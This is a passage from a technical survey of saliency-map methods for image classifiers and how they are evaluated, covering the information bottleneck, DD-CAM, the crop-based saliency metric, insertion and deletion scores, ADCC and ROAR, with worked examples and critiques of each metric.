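A channel mask treats all positions alike. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, give every activation in a layer its own mask value λ, and replace what they remove with noise. An activation R becomes

Z = λ × R + (1 − λ) × ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and spread as that feature usually has. With λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and with λ = 0 the later layers receive only noise. Noise of this kind keeps the input to later layers in a familiar range, which zeros may not.

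This design is an information bottleneck, because the noise limits how much the later layers can learn about the image. The loss is

classification loss + β × information

and the information is a sum over all activations. For an activation z standard deviations from its mean, the amount in bits is

[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²z²)/2 − 1/2] / ln 2

An activation two standard deviations above its mean transmits no information at λ = 0, 1.2 bits at λ = 0.5, and 4.9 bits at λ = 0.9. An activation at its mean transmits only 0.5 bits at λ = 0.5. The penalty for keeping an activation therefore depends on how unusual it is, whereas an area penalty is the same for every pixel.

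The search starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere and takes 10 steps of Adam, with 10 different draws of noise at each step. Layers that skip positions ignore parts of their input, which would give the mask a grid pattern, so Schulz and colleagues smooth λ during the search. They then add up the bits over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to the image's size. In one picture, monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none.

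The sum is an upper bound on the true information because it treats the activations as independent. If a position scores zero, the classifier can therefore make its prediction without the information there. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may still use that position when there is no noise, and that the search may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the class.

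The constant β sets the trade-off, much as an area weight does. For one image, raising β from 0.1/k to 100/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer, lowered the class probability from 0.99 to 0.65. At 1,000/k the probability was zero and the map was blank.

Schulz and colleagues also trained a network, the Readout Bottleneck, to predict λ in one step. It runs the classifier once without noise, collects feature maps from several depths, resizes them to the grid of the bottleneck layer and passes them through three small layers. It then runs the classifier again with the predicted noise. To compare the versions, they used images in which the object fills less than a third of the area. For a hand-drawn box containing n pixels, they counted how many of the n top-ranked pixels fell inside it.

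| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Readout Bottleneck | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Search for each image | 0.620 | 0.593 |

The trained version also did worse when Schulz and colleagues removed tiles of the image in order of importance, even though it uses several layers to predict the mask. They recommend optimising a separate mask for each image instead.

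### DD-CAM

All the searches so far adjust continuous values. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) instead removes whole units, by setting them to zero, until none can be removed without changing the top label. A unit is a feature map of the last convolutional layer in a convolutional network, or one of the 196 patch tokens entering the final block in a vision transformer.

They use delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the few parts that cause the crash. Here the label takes the place of the crash:

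1. Run the classifier once and store the units and the top label.
2. Divide the remaining units into n groups, starting with n = 2.
3. Set one group to zero and run the later layers again. If the label survives, discard the group for good and return to step 2 with n = 2. Otherwise try the next group.
4. If no group can go, double n, up to one group for each unit, and try again.
5. Stop when the groups are single units and none can go.

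Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight units, of which only 2 and 4 matter and the classifier needs both:

| Units left | Groups tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} | Discard 5 to 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | Neither can go |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1} | Discard 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2, 3}, {4} | Neither can go |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2}, {3} | Discard 3 |
| 2, 4 | {2}, {4} | Neither can go, so stop |

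This takes 11 tests, more than trying each of the eight units once. The method is useful when there are hundreds of units and few of them matter, because early tests can discard half at a time. The number of tests grows roughly with M log M for M units in favourable cases and with M² in the worst case.

Like one of Carter and colleagues' sufficient input subsets, the result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit would make it insufficient, but it may not be the smallest sufficient set.

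#### A gap in the shortcut

In networks such as ResNet-50, each feature map contributes separately to every class score. Khadka and colleagues therefore test each unit only once there and state that the result is still 1-minimal. Separate contributions do not guarantee 1-minimality, because the label depends on a comparison between classes.

The earlier photograph of a seal with a ball is a counterexample. If separate feature maps detect the head, the flippers and the ball, a single pass in that order removes only the ball, even though either of the other two could then be removed as well. The full algorithm would avoid this because it restarts testing after every removal.

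#### Results

DD-CAM weights each remaining unit by how far the class score falls without it, adds up the weighted units and enlarges the resulting map. Khadka and colleagues compared these maps with those of seven other methods in the same family on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average percentage fall in confidence when the classifier receives only the highlighted region (lower is better) and when it receives the image with that region removed (higher is better).

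| Networks | Region only, DD-CAM | Region only, best other | Region removed, DD-CAM | Region removed, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 39.8 | 39.5 |

DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 comparisons, which also covered measures such as map compactness. Its lead in the table is at most 1.2 points, except in the first test on vision transformers. It took 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image, compared with a few hundredths of a second for Grad-CAM.

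The difference was larger on 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of disease. The overlap between map and box, as a share of their combined area, was 0.26 for DD-CAM, 0.18 for the next best method and 0.06 for Grad-CAM. Even DD-CAM's maps therefore missed much of the box or spread well beyond it.

These comparisons test the enlarged maps, but the guarantee covers only the units. A small set of feature maps can still highlight most of the image, and the algorithm does not check whether the classifier would predict the same label from the region shown to the user alone.

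### From feature-map positions to pixels

Every method in this section enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the photograph, treating each position as if it described the pixels beneath it. Schulz and colleagues justify this by saying that convolutional networks preserve locality, but the networks do so only loosely. In the ResNet-50 layer that the bottleneck uses, each position can in theory depend on a square about 90 pixels wide, and a position in the middle of the last layer can depend on the entire image. The guarantee about positions with zero bits therefore does not extend to the pixels beneath them, because information from those pixels may reach the classifier through a neighbouring position.

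Using one weight for a whole feature map can also produce positive scores for parts of the image that the network cannot use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the class activation methods they examined still gave that part positive scores. They also proved that Grad-CAM can do this in a simple network with random starting weights.

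Suppose a feature map has two positions, with an activation of 3 in the upper half of the image and 2 in the lower half, and the later layers use only the upper one. The gradient of the class score is 1 for the upper position and 0 for the lower. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get a weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by it. The upper half scores 1.5 and the lower half scores 1, although nothing in the lower half can affect the prediction.

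Optimising the weights does not necessarily help. Opti-CAM runs the classifier on the edited image, but including pixels that the classifier ignores cannot lower the class score, so without an area penalty nothing in the objective discourages including them. DD-CAM has to keep or drop each feature map as a whole. The bottleneck avoids this error because it can add noise to the lower position alone.

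For vision transformers the objection is stronger, because by the final block a token over the sky may hold evidence about the seal. DD-CAM also keeps the classification token every time, and this token has already gathered information from every patch, so a patch token can be dispensable even though the classifier relied on its patch earlier. Khadka and colleagues concede that enlarging the maps makes them imprecise, and say that using only the most critical units reduces the problem. But selecting fewer units doesn't narrow down which pixels each one depends on, and finding that out requires editing the pixels and rerunning the whole classifier.

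## The saliency metric based on crop size and class probability

To test a saliency map on the pixels themselves, one can show the classifier only the region that the map marks. A fill around that region could add evidence, so Dabkowski and Gal cut the region out of the photograph instead. Their saliency metric works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold and mark every pixel whose map value exceeds it.
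2. Draw the tightest rectangle that contains all the marked pixels.
3. Crop the image to that rectangle and stretch the crop to the classifier's input size, ignoring its proportions.
4. Run the classifier and note the probability p of the chosen class.
5. With a as the crop's share of the image area, compute

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

using natural logarithms. Lower values are better. Cropping also guards against mask artifacts. A mask of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values with which to form a pattern, while four numbers define a rectangle.

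The area has a floor of 0.05 because the logarithm falls without limit as a approaches zero. The last column shows what would happen without the floor.

| Crop | a | p | Metric | Without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A quarter of the image | 0.25 | 0.8 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| 2%, class still clear | 0.02 | 0.8 | −2.77 | −3.69 |
| 2%, class lost | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
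| One pixel, chance level for 1,000 classes | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 3.91 | −3.92 |

For the whole image, the first term is zero, so the score is −log p. The best possible score is log 0.05, or about −3.00. Without the 0.05 floor, a single pixel containing no information about the class would beat that score.

Above the area floor, the score depends only on the ratio of the crop's area a to the class probability p, so halving the area offsets halving the probability. A crop of half the image with a probability of 0.9 scores −0.59, and a crop of a fifth of the image with a probability of 0.4 scores −0.69. Lower scores are better, so the metric favors the second crop, even though the classifier is no longer confident and the crop would not meet the definition of a smallest sufficient region.

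### The published scores

Dabkowski and Gal scored crops of ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet as the classifier:

| Source of the crop | Average metric |
|---|---|
| Hand-drawn boxes around the objects | 0.284 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 0.451 |
| Box in the centre covering half the image | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 1.366 |

The masking network scores 0.133 better than the gradient, which is equivalent to crops about 12% smaller at the same class probability. Its score is close to that of the hand-drawn boxes, which Dabkowski and Gal take as support for the claim that its masks are interpretable. They also expect a good saliency map and a good classifier to give negative values, but even the hand-drawn boxes do not.

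The averages are high mainly because of photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The metric uses the probability p of the true label, and −log p has no upper limit. Suppose p is 0.9 for seven photographs and 0.01 for three. The average for the whole images is 1.46, and the three failures account for 95% of the total. If cropping raised p from 0.01 to 0.1 in those three, the average would improve by 0.69, as much as if every crop had shrunk by half. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 in the other seven would improve it by only 0.07. Maps can therefore get a good average by helping the classifier correct its mistakes, which is different from explaining its predictions. The lead of 0.133 could come entirely from a hundredfold rise in p on 3% of the images.

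### A rectangle around two seals

The metric has no deletion term, so it does not matter what the rest of the image contains. Take the two seals again, where either is enough for a probability of 0.95, and suppose that each fills a rectangle:

| Marked region | Area of the box | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −2.25 |
| B | 15% | −1.85 |
| Both, side by side | 25% | −1.34 |
| Both, at opposite edges | 70% | −0.31 |

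Marking only A gets the best score, although the prediction would stay the same if A were removed. Marking both seals scores worse the farther apart they are, even though the mask stays the same size. If the classifier needs both regions, A alone scores 1.61, so the larger box around both scores better, but its score still worsens with distance.

In the last row, 45% of the image is inside the box but not part of either seal. The classifier also receives this background, so the probability may depend on pixels outside the saliency map's marked area. Because only the mask's outermost pixels determine the box, a thin outline around a seal scores as well as a mask over the whole animal.

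### Cropping also enlarges

Stretching a crop makes the object larger in the classifier's input, which can raise p by itself. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much framing can matter. They resized each image to 36 scales, took crops at nine positions, and counted a success if the classifier labelled any of the 324 versions correctly. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.75% to 96.78%, and the older AlexNet's rose from 56.16% to 90.03%. Random guessing with 324 attempts would reach 32.4%.

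These are upper limits, because choosing the best version requires knowing the answer. But Taesiri and colleagues also found that simply zooming in on the centre increased the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained network they tested. It did not help CLIP, which was trained on images and text from the internet and seems to require some background around an object. A tight crop can therefore score differently for two classifiers partly because they work best with different framing.

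Dabkowski and Gal's own table contains a hint of the effect. With the area term subtracted, −log p averages 1.338 for the centre box and 1.366 for the whole image, so GoogLeNet did slightly better, on average, with half of each photograph removed.

### The threshold

A single stray pixel can change the score substantially. If a map marks a seal in 10% of the image and one pixel near the opposite corner, the box may cover 80% of the image. Raising the threshold to drop that pixel improves the score by log 8, or 2.08, which is more than the range of scores in the GoogLeNet table.

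Researchers choose the threshold in different ways. Phang and colleagues set it at each mask's average value and draw the box around the largest connected piece. This removes stray pixels, but if an image contains two separate seals, it also discards one of them. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) tunes the threshold on 100 held-out images. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tries 20 thresholds for every image, from 0 to 95% of the map's highest value, and keeps the lowest score, so a map has 20 chances to score well by luck. Because these methods differ, scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same classifier.

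### Maps that ignore the image

Phang and colleagues included fixed baselines when they compared masking networks on images held out from ImageNet's training set:

| Source of the crop | Metric |
|---|---|
| Centre box, half the image | −0.09 |
| Best masking network on this metric (fixed classifier, DFNet fill) | −0.03 |
| Network reading layers 4 and 5, fixed classifier | 0.04 |
| Network reading layers 4 and 5, co-trained classifier | 0.11 |
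| Whole image | 0.44 |
| Network reading layer 2, co-trained classifier | 0.62 |
| Nothing | 4.72 |

None of the trained networks beats the centre box, which depends on neither the image nor the classifier. Cropping to the centre halves the area but lowers the geometric mean of the class probability only from 0.64 to 0.55. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map can score well on this metric by selecting the centre of the image.

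A score near zero is therefore not evidence that a map has found what the classifier uses. The comparison also doesn't prove that the networks learned nothing, because the centre box had a localisation error of 68.1%, compared with 36.1% for the network that read layers 4 and 5 with a fixed classifier. Phang and colleagues selected their networks by localisation error, and neither that choice nor their thresholds favoured small crops. In the GoogLeNet table, the same kind of centre box scores worse than every saliency method. Its rank depends on the classifier, the images and the way each method turns a map into a box, so each comparison needs its own centre baseline.

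Phang and colleagues' final co-trained network scored 0.52 on ImageNet's official validation images, worse than the 0.32 of Dabkowski and Gal's network, although Phang and colleagues' network was slightly better at localisation. They suggest that their network scored worse because it does not receive the true label.

Gupta and colleagues tested the centre bias directly, using ResNet-50 as the classifier and 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their baselines included a smooth bump in the middle of the image and random noise. They repeated the test on crops taken from the corners of the photographs, so that the objects were no longer centred.

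| Map | Ordinary images | Corner crops |
|---|---|---|
| Bump in the centre | −0.97 | 0.46 |
| Gupta and colleagues' optimised masks | −0.90 | −0.25 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | −0.85 | −0.25 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Gradient times pixel value | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| Random noise | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Phang and colleagues | −0.27 | −0.25 |

On ordinary images, the bump beat every method in the table, and random noise tied with a gradient method. On corner crops, the bump did far worse, which confirms that it had benefited from centred objects, but the metric no longer distinguished the real methods from noise. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their thresholds were too coarse. They found similar ties on the small images of CIFAR-10, where noise, a gradient method and two versions of their own masks all scored 0.22. On the full ImageNet with ResNet-18, only their smoothed masks stood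 out, scoring 0.15 against 0.32 for noise.

### Is it a concentration of information?

Dabkowski and Gal interpret the metric as a relative amount of information, or the "concentration of information" in the crop. In information theory, −log p is the surprise at an event of probability p. A randomly chosen pixel falls inside the crop with probability a. When a is above the floor, s is therefore the surprise at the class minus the surprise at hitting the crop, so the arithmetic behind their interpretation is right.

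However, neither quantity is the information that the crop provides about the class, which would compare p with the class's probability before the classifier receives any pixels. With 1,000 equally likely classes, a crop that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.8 provides log 800, or 6.7 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Dividing this by the area would give information per unit of area. The metric instead measures −s = log(p/a), the logarithm of probability per unit of area, so "concentration of probability" would be an accurate name for it.

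Area is also a poor measure of how much information a crop contains. A patch of leopard fur can have the same area as a patch of clear sky but contain much more detail. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) instead estimate information from the size of the compressed image file. They start with a fully blurred image, sharpen its regions in the order the saliency map ranks them, and plot the classifier's performance against the estimated information. This tests the whole ranking. Kapishnikov and colleagues object that the smallest sufficient region alone misses less important regions that may still be useful or reveal a problem. However, their test reintroduces a fill, which cropping avoids, because the rest of the image stays blurred.

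### Confidence gain

Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018), in *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance*, proposed two related scores that use a mask instead of a crop. They start from a base image, which is either blurred or black, and restore the highest-ranked 5% or 25% of the pixels. The simple confidence gain is

(p_restored − p_base) / (p_full − p_base)

where the three probabilities are for the partly restored image, the base image and the full photograph. For the concise confidence gain, they enlarge the region at its edges until the classifier gives the correct label, compute the gain again and divide it by the region's share of the image.

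Suppose the class probability is 0.05 for the base image, 0.85 for the photograph and 0.65 with a quarter of the pixels restored. The simple gain is then 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the label is already correct at that point, the concise gain is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. When the base probability is near 0 and the full one near 1, the concise gain is almost p/a, the ratio that the saliency metric puts inside a logarithm. Selvaraj and colleagues likewise describe the concise gain as a density of information. Unlike the crop metric, it requires a correct label and does not add unmarked pixels to fill a box.

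One comparison tested occlusion, gradients and contrastive excitation backprop on photographs of places and of the floors of a building. With a blurred base and 25% of the pixels, excitation backprop had the highest simple gain on both collections, 0.71 on the floors and 0.50 on the places. Replacing the blur with black lowered its gain on the floors to 0.39, so subtracting the base probability does not remove the influence of the fill. Excitation backprop also did not always rank first. With 5% of the pixels and a blurred base, one version of the gradient method had a concise gain of 2.37 on the floors, compared with 2.08 for excitation backprop.

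Keeping only the pixels on which two methods agreed raised the concise gain, which rewards small regions, but usually lowered the simple gain. Selvaraj and colleagues also left out images whose restored version had a lower probability than the base. They attribute such cases to an unsuitable base, such as a black image for the class "night". But a map that marks the wrong pixels can also cause them, so leaving these images out can hide the map's failures.

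### Use in 2025 and 2026

Lindl and colleagues used the crop metric as recently as July 2026 to compare three versions of LIME, a method that hides random groups of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. Ordinary LIME covers each group with its average colour, LIME-G replaces it with generated content, and their own version, LILI, uses a newer generative model and can also hide a few extra pixels around each group. The crop metric suits this comparison because it doesn't fill in hidden pixels, so it gives none of the three an advantage.

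On 100 ImageNet photographs with the classifier InceptionV3, the best version of LILI averaged −1.82, the best version of LIME-G −1.74 and ordinary LIME −1.63. These scores use the class that the classifier predicted instead of the true label, which avoids the largest penalties for misclassified photographs. The medians were lower, at −2.01, −1.94 and −1.76, so some poor crops still pulled the averages up. The gap between LILI and LIME-G is smaller than the range across LILI's own settings, from −1.69 to −1.82. The comparison also did not include a centre box or a random map, so it is unclear how much of each score comes from the map.

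Other recent work mostly uses different tests. P-TAME (2025) and DD-CAM (2026) measure how much confidence falls on masked images. Trędowicz and colleagues cite Dabkowski and Gal's paper but score their masks with ROAD.

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, keep the idea of a penalty on size but add the missing test of what lies outside the region. Their score, MSI, is the average of two differences, minus the marked share of the image:

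- accuracy with only the marked region visible, minus accuracy with only the rest visible
- average accuracy as the marked pixels appear in order of importance, minus average accuracy as they disappear

If either of two seals is enough for the correct label, a binary mask over seal A scores (0 + 1)/2 − 0.10 = 0.40, and a mask over both scores (1 + 1)/2 − 0.25 = 0.75. MSI therefore ranks the mask over both seals higher, wherever they are in the photograph, while the crop metric ranks the mask over A higher. The threshold is still a weakness because Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the value that maximises the score for a given model and dataset.

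## Insertion, deletion and confidence-drop scores

The crop metric judges a saliency map by a single rectangle. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores that test the whole map. Both rank the pixels from most to least important and change the image step by step. The deletion score works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
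2. Set the next few pixels in the ranking to a constant colour and record the probability again.
3. Repeat step 2 until none of the original pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A low area is better, because the probability should fall sharply once the most important pixels are removed. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and for this score a high area is better.

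Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred background for insertion because pixels restored on a plain one might form an oval that the classifier takes for a balloon. Blur makes such hard edges less of a problem. They don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The two scores therefore differ in both fill and direction, and either difference can cause a gap between them.

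### Which score tests which objective

Suppose a photograph consists of five equal parts: seal A, seal B, a rock, the water and the sky. As before, the probability of "seal" is 0.95 if at least one seal is visible and 0.02 otherwise. A map that ranks the parts in the order listed produces these curves:

| Parts removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
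| Probability during insertion | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each step adds a strip to the area, 0.2 wide and as high as the average of the probabilities at its two ends. The deletion score is 0.2 × (0.95 + 0.485 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.30, and the insertion score is 0.2 × (0.485 + 4 × 0.95) = 0.86.

For comparison, a second map also ranks seal A first but ranks seal B last. The table includes a classifier that needs both seals.

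| Classifier | Position of seal B in the ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Second | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Either is enough | Last | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Needs both | Second | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Needs both | Last | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If either seal is enough for the classifier's prediction, only the deletion score penalises the map that missed seal B, whereas if the classifier needs both seals, only the insertion score penalises it. Insertion corresponds to the sufficiency objective and deletion to the deletion objective, so a method that optimises only one objective can do badly on the other score.

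### Masks that leave pixels tied

Both scores require a complete ranking of the parts, which a nearly binary mask does not provide. If a mask gives seal A a value of 1 and everything else 0, the other four parts are tied. When either seal alone is enough for the prediction, the deletion score can then range from 0.30, if the software happens to remove seal B second, to 0.86, if it removes seal B last.

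One way to avoid arbitrary choices is to stop removing pixels when the ranking runs out. *A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) did this with gradient maps in which many pixels were zero. The share of unchanged predictions stopped falling after about 50% of the pixels had been removed for one kind of map and 80% for another, because no ranked pixels were left. For a mask that covers 2% of the image, the curve would be flat over the other 98%, and the area under the curve would mostly measure the height of that flat part.

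Another option is to measure only the start of the curve. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies use the first 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Scores computed over different ranges are not comparable. Singh and Namboodiri's method avoids this problem because it optimises a ranking of all the pixels.

### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

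The two scores also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) computed maps on grids of various sizes for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Finer grids, which gave sharper maps, improved deletion scores, while coarser grids improved insertion scores. A spread-out map does well on insertion because it also restores secondary evidence early.

*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph and so tests the classifier on similar images, whereas insertion starts from a very different image. But the deletion images are similar to the photograph only for the first few steps, since a deletion curve also ends with a blank image. A few well-placed artifacts can also lower the score most in those early steps.

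Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off when they removed a checkerboard pattern from saliency maps. They replaced the layers that caused the pattern and retrained the replacements to give the same outputs. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, insertion scores improved by 2.1%, but deletion scores, where lower is better, rose by 11.8%. The best layer for computing a map also depended on the score. For the DeepLIFT method on ResNet-50, it was in the network's third stage for insertion and in the first for deletion.

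### Average drop and average increase

Two simpler scores run the classifier once on the image multiplied by the saliency map. If y is the class probability for the full image and o the probability for the masked one, then for each image

- the drop is 100 × max(0, y − o) / y
- the increase is 100 if o is greater than y, and 0 otherwise

and both scores are averages over many images. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25 and the increase 0. If it rises from 0.8 to 0.81, the drop is 0 and the increase 100.

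Neither score accounts for the size of the region, so a map can do well by keeping everything. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. They tested it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Method | Drop, VGG-16 (lower is better) | Increase, VGG-16 (higher is better) | Drop, ResNet-50 | Increase, ResNet-50 |
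|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 33.0 | 24.3 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 8.6 | 46.0 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.2 | 45.5 | 0.4 | 47.5 |

Hiding one corner barely changes the probability, but the change is upward almost half of the time, and the increase score counts every rise equally, whatever its size. In Poppi and colleagues' table, Fake-CAM beat the real methods on the drop for all six networks, but Score-CAM had a higher increase on ResNet-101 (47.9 against 44.0) and ResNeXt-101 (47.7 against 42.4), although they write that Fake-CAM won on both scores for every network. Measuring the size of the rise instead, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tests of Opti-CAM, removes most of Fake-CAM's advantage.

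Insertion and deletion also expose Fake-CAM, because nearly all its pixels have the same saliency value. With ResNet-50, it scored 0.39 on insertion and 0.38 on deletion, compared with 0.48 and 0.17 for Grad-CAM.

Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score, ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- coherency, the correlation between the map for the full image and the map for the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1
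- 1 minus complexity, where complexity is the average value of the map
- 1 minus the average drop, as a fraction

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of its parts is low. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the parts are 0.69, 0.84 and 0.34, which gives an ADCC of 0.54. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its second part is close to zero, which makes its ADCC close to zero too.

A different trivial map, a fixed box covering half of every image, can still score well on ADCC. Its coherency is 1, because the map never changes, and its complexity is 0.5. Even if the box halved the classifier's confidence, ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 2) = 0.60, higher than Grad-CAM's score on VGG-16. ADCC also has no term for the evidence outside the map, so like the average drop it tests only sufficiency.

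### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text

Researchers who explain text classifiers use the same two tests, with words in place of pixels. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, calls them sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define them as

- sufficiency = (probability from the highlighted words alone) − (probability from the full text)
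- comprehensiveness = (probability from the full text) − (probability without the highlighted words)

where the probability is that of the label the classifier gives the full text. Suppose a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. If the highlighted words alone give 65%, sufficiency is −0.05. Each measure corresponds to a single point on an insertion or deletion curve.

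The direction of these scores varies between papers. Lower sufficiency values are better in the original ERASER definition, but Hsia and colleagues reversed the sign so that higher values are better. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses "pixel deletion" for two procedures, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first. In the second, a good map keeps the probability high for as long as possible. If the fill is the same, this procedure produces exactly the images of an insertion test in reverse order, so it tests sufficiency.

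### Do the scores agree?

Even scores with the same name can differ widely. The table shows five published results for Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Source | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.147 | 0.663 |
| Herdt and colleagues | 0.147 | 0.684 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 0.175 | 0.485 |
| Xuan and colleagues | 0.180 | 0.689 |

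In the first of these studies, RISE beat Grad-CAM by 0.016 on deletion and 0.050 on insertion. Both leads are smaller than the spread in the table. Possible causes of the spread include the fill, the number of pixels per step and the choice of images.

Tomsett and colleagues tested agreement more directly. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and computed four kinds of saliency map for all 10,000 test images. They added an edge detector, which ignores the classifier entirely. Then they scored every map in three ways:

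- the average fall in probability as up to 100 pixels disappear, most relevant first (higher is better)
- the same, least relevant first (lower is better)
- faithfulness, the correlation between a pixel's saliency and the fall in probability when only that pixel changes

They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

The first two scores ranked the methods in opposite orders. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the best methods were gradient times input and SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the two best, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of even colour, and that painting over these areas with the average colour removes little information.

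The rankings also changed from image to image. Krippendorff's α measures how consistent they are, with 1 for identical rankings on every image and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over thousands of images can therefore be precise and still be a poor guide to which method is best for the next image.

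For maps from the same method, the correlation between the first two scores across images ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Tomsett and colleagues describe this agreement as highly variable, but the positive sign is a bigger problem. A good map should score high on the first and low on the second, so the correlation should be negative if both scores measure quality. The positive values suggest that some images simply lose confidence easily, whichever pixels are removed. The study covers one network and very small images, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable.

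Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, apply the same reliability tests to scores that don't remove pixels and so need no fill. They arrange four photographs in a square, two of them from the chosen class, and measure how much of the map's positive importance falls on those two. This assumes that the evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs with that label, so it cannot reveal a classifier whose "seal" score is raised by a picture of something else.

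### Retraining after removal

To separate the effect of lost evidence from that of an unfamiliar image, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrain the classifier on edited images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has these steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
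3. Train a new classifier from random weights on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images. A lower accuracy means a better map.

They trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

Retraining greatly improves a network's accuracy on images with missing pixels. ResNet-50 classifies 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels missing, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

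Three popular methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) seemed to find important pixels when the classifier wasn't retrained, but after retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. The accuracies were then closer together, so this version was worse at distinguishing between methods. A new network can apparently learn to classify from almost any modest selection of pixels.

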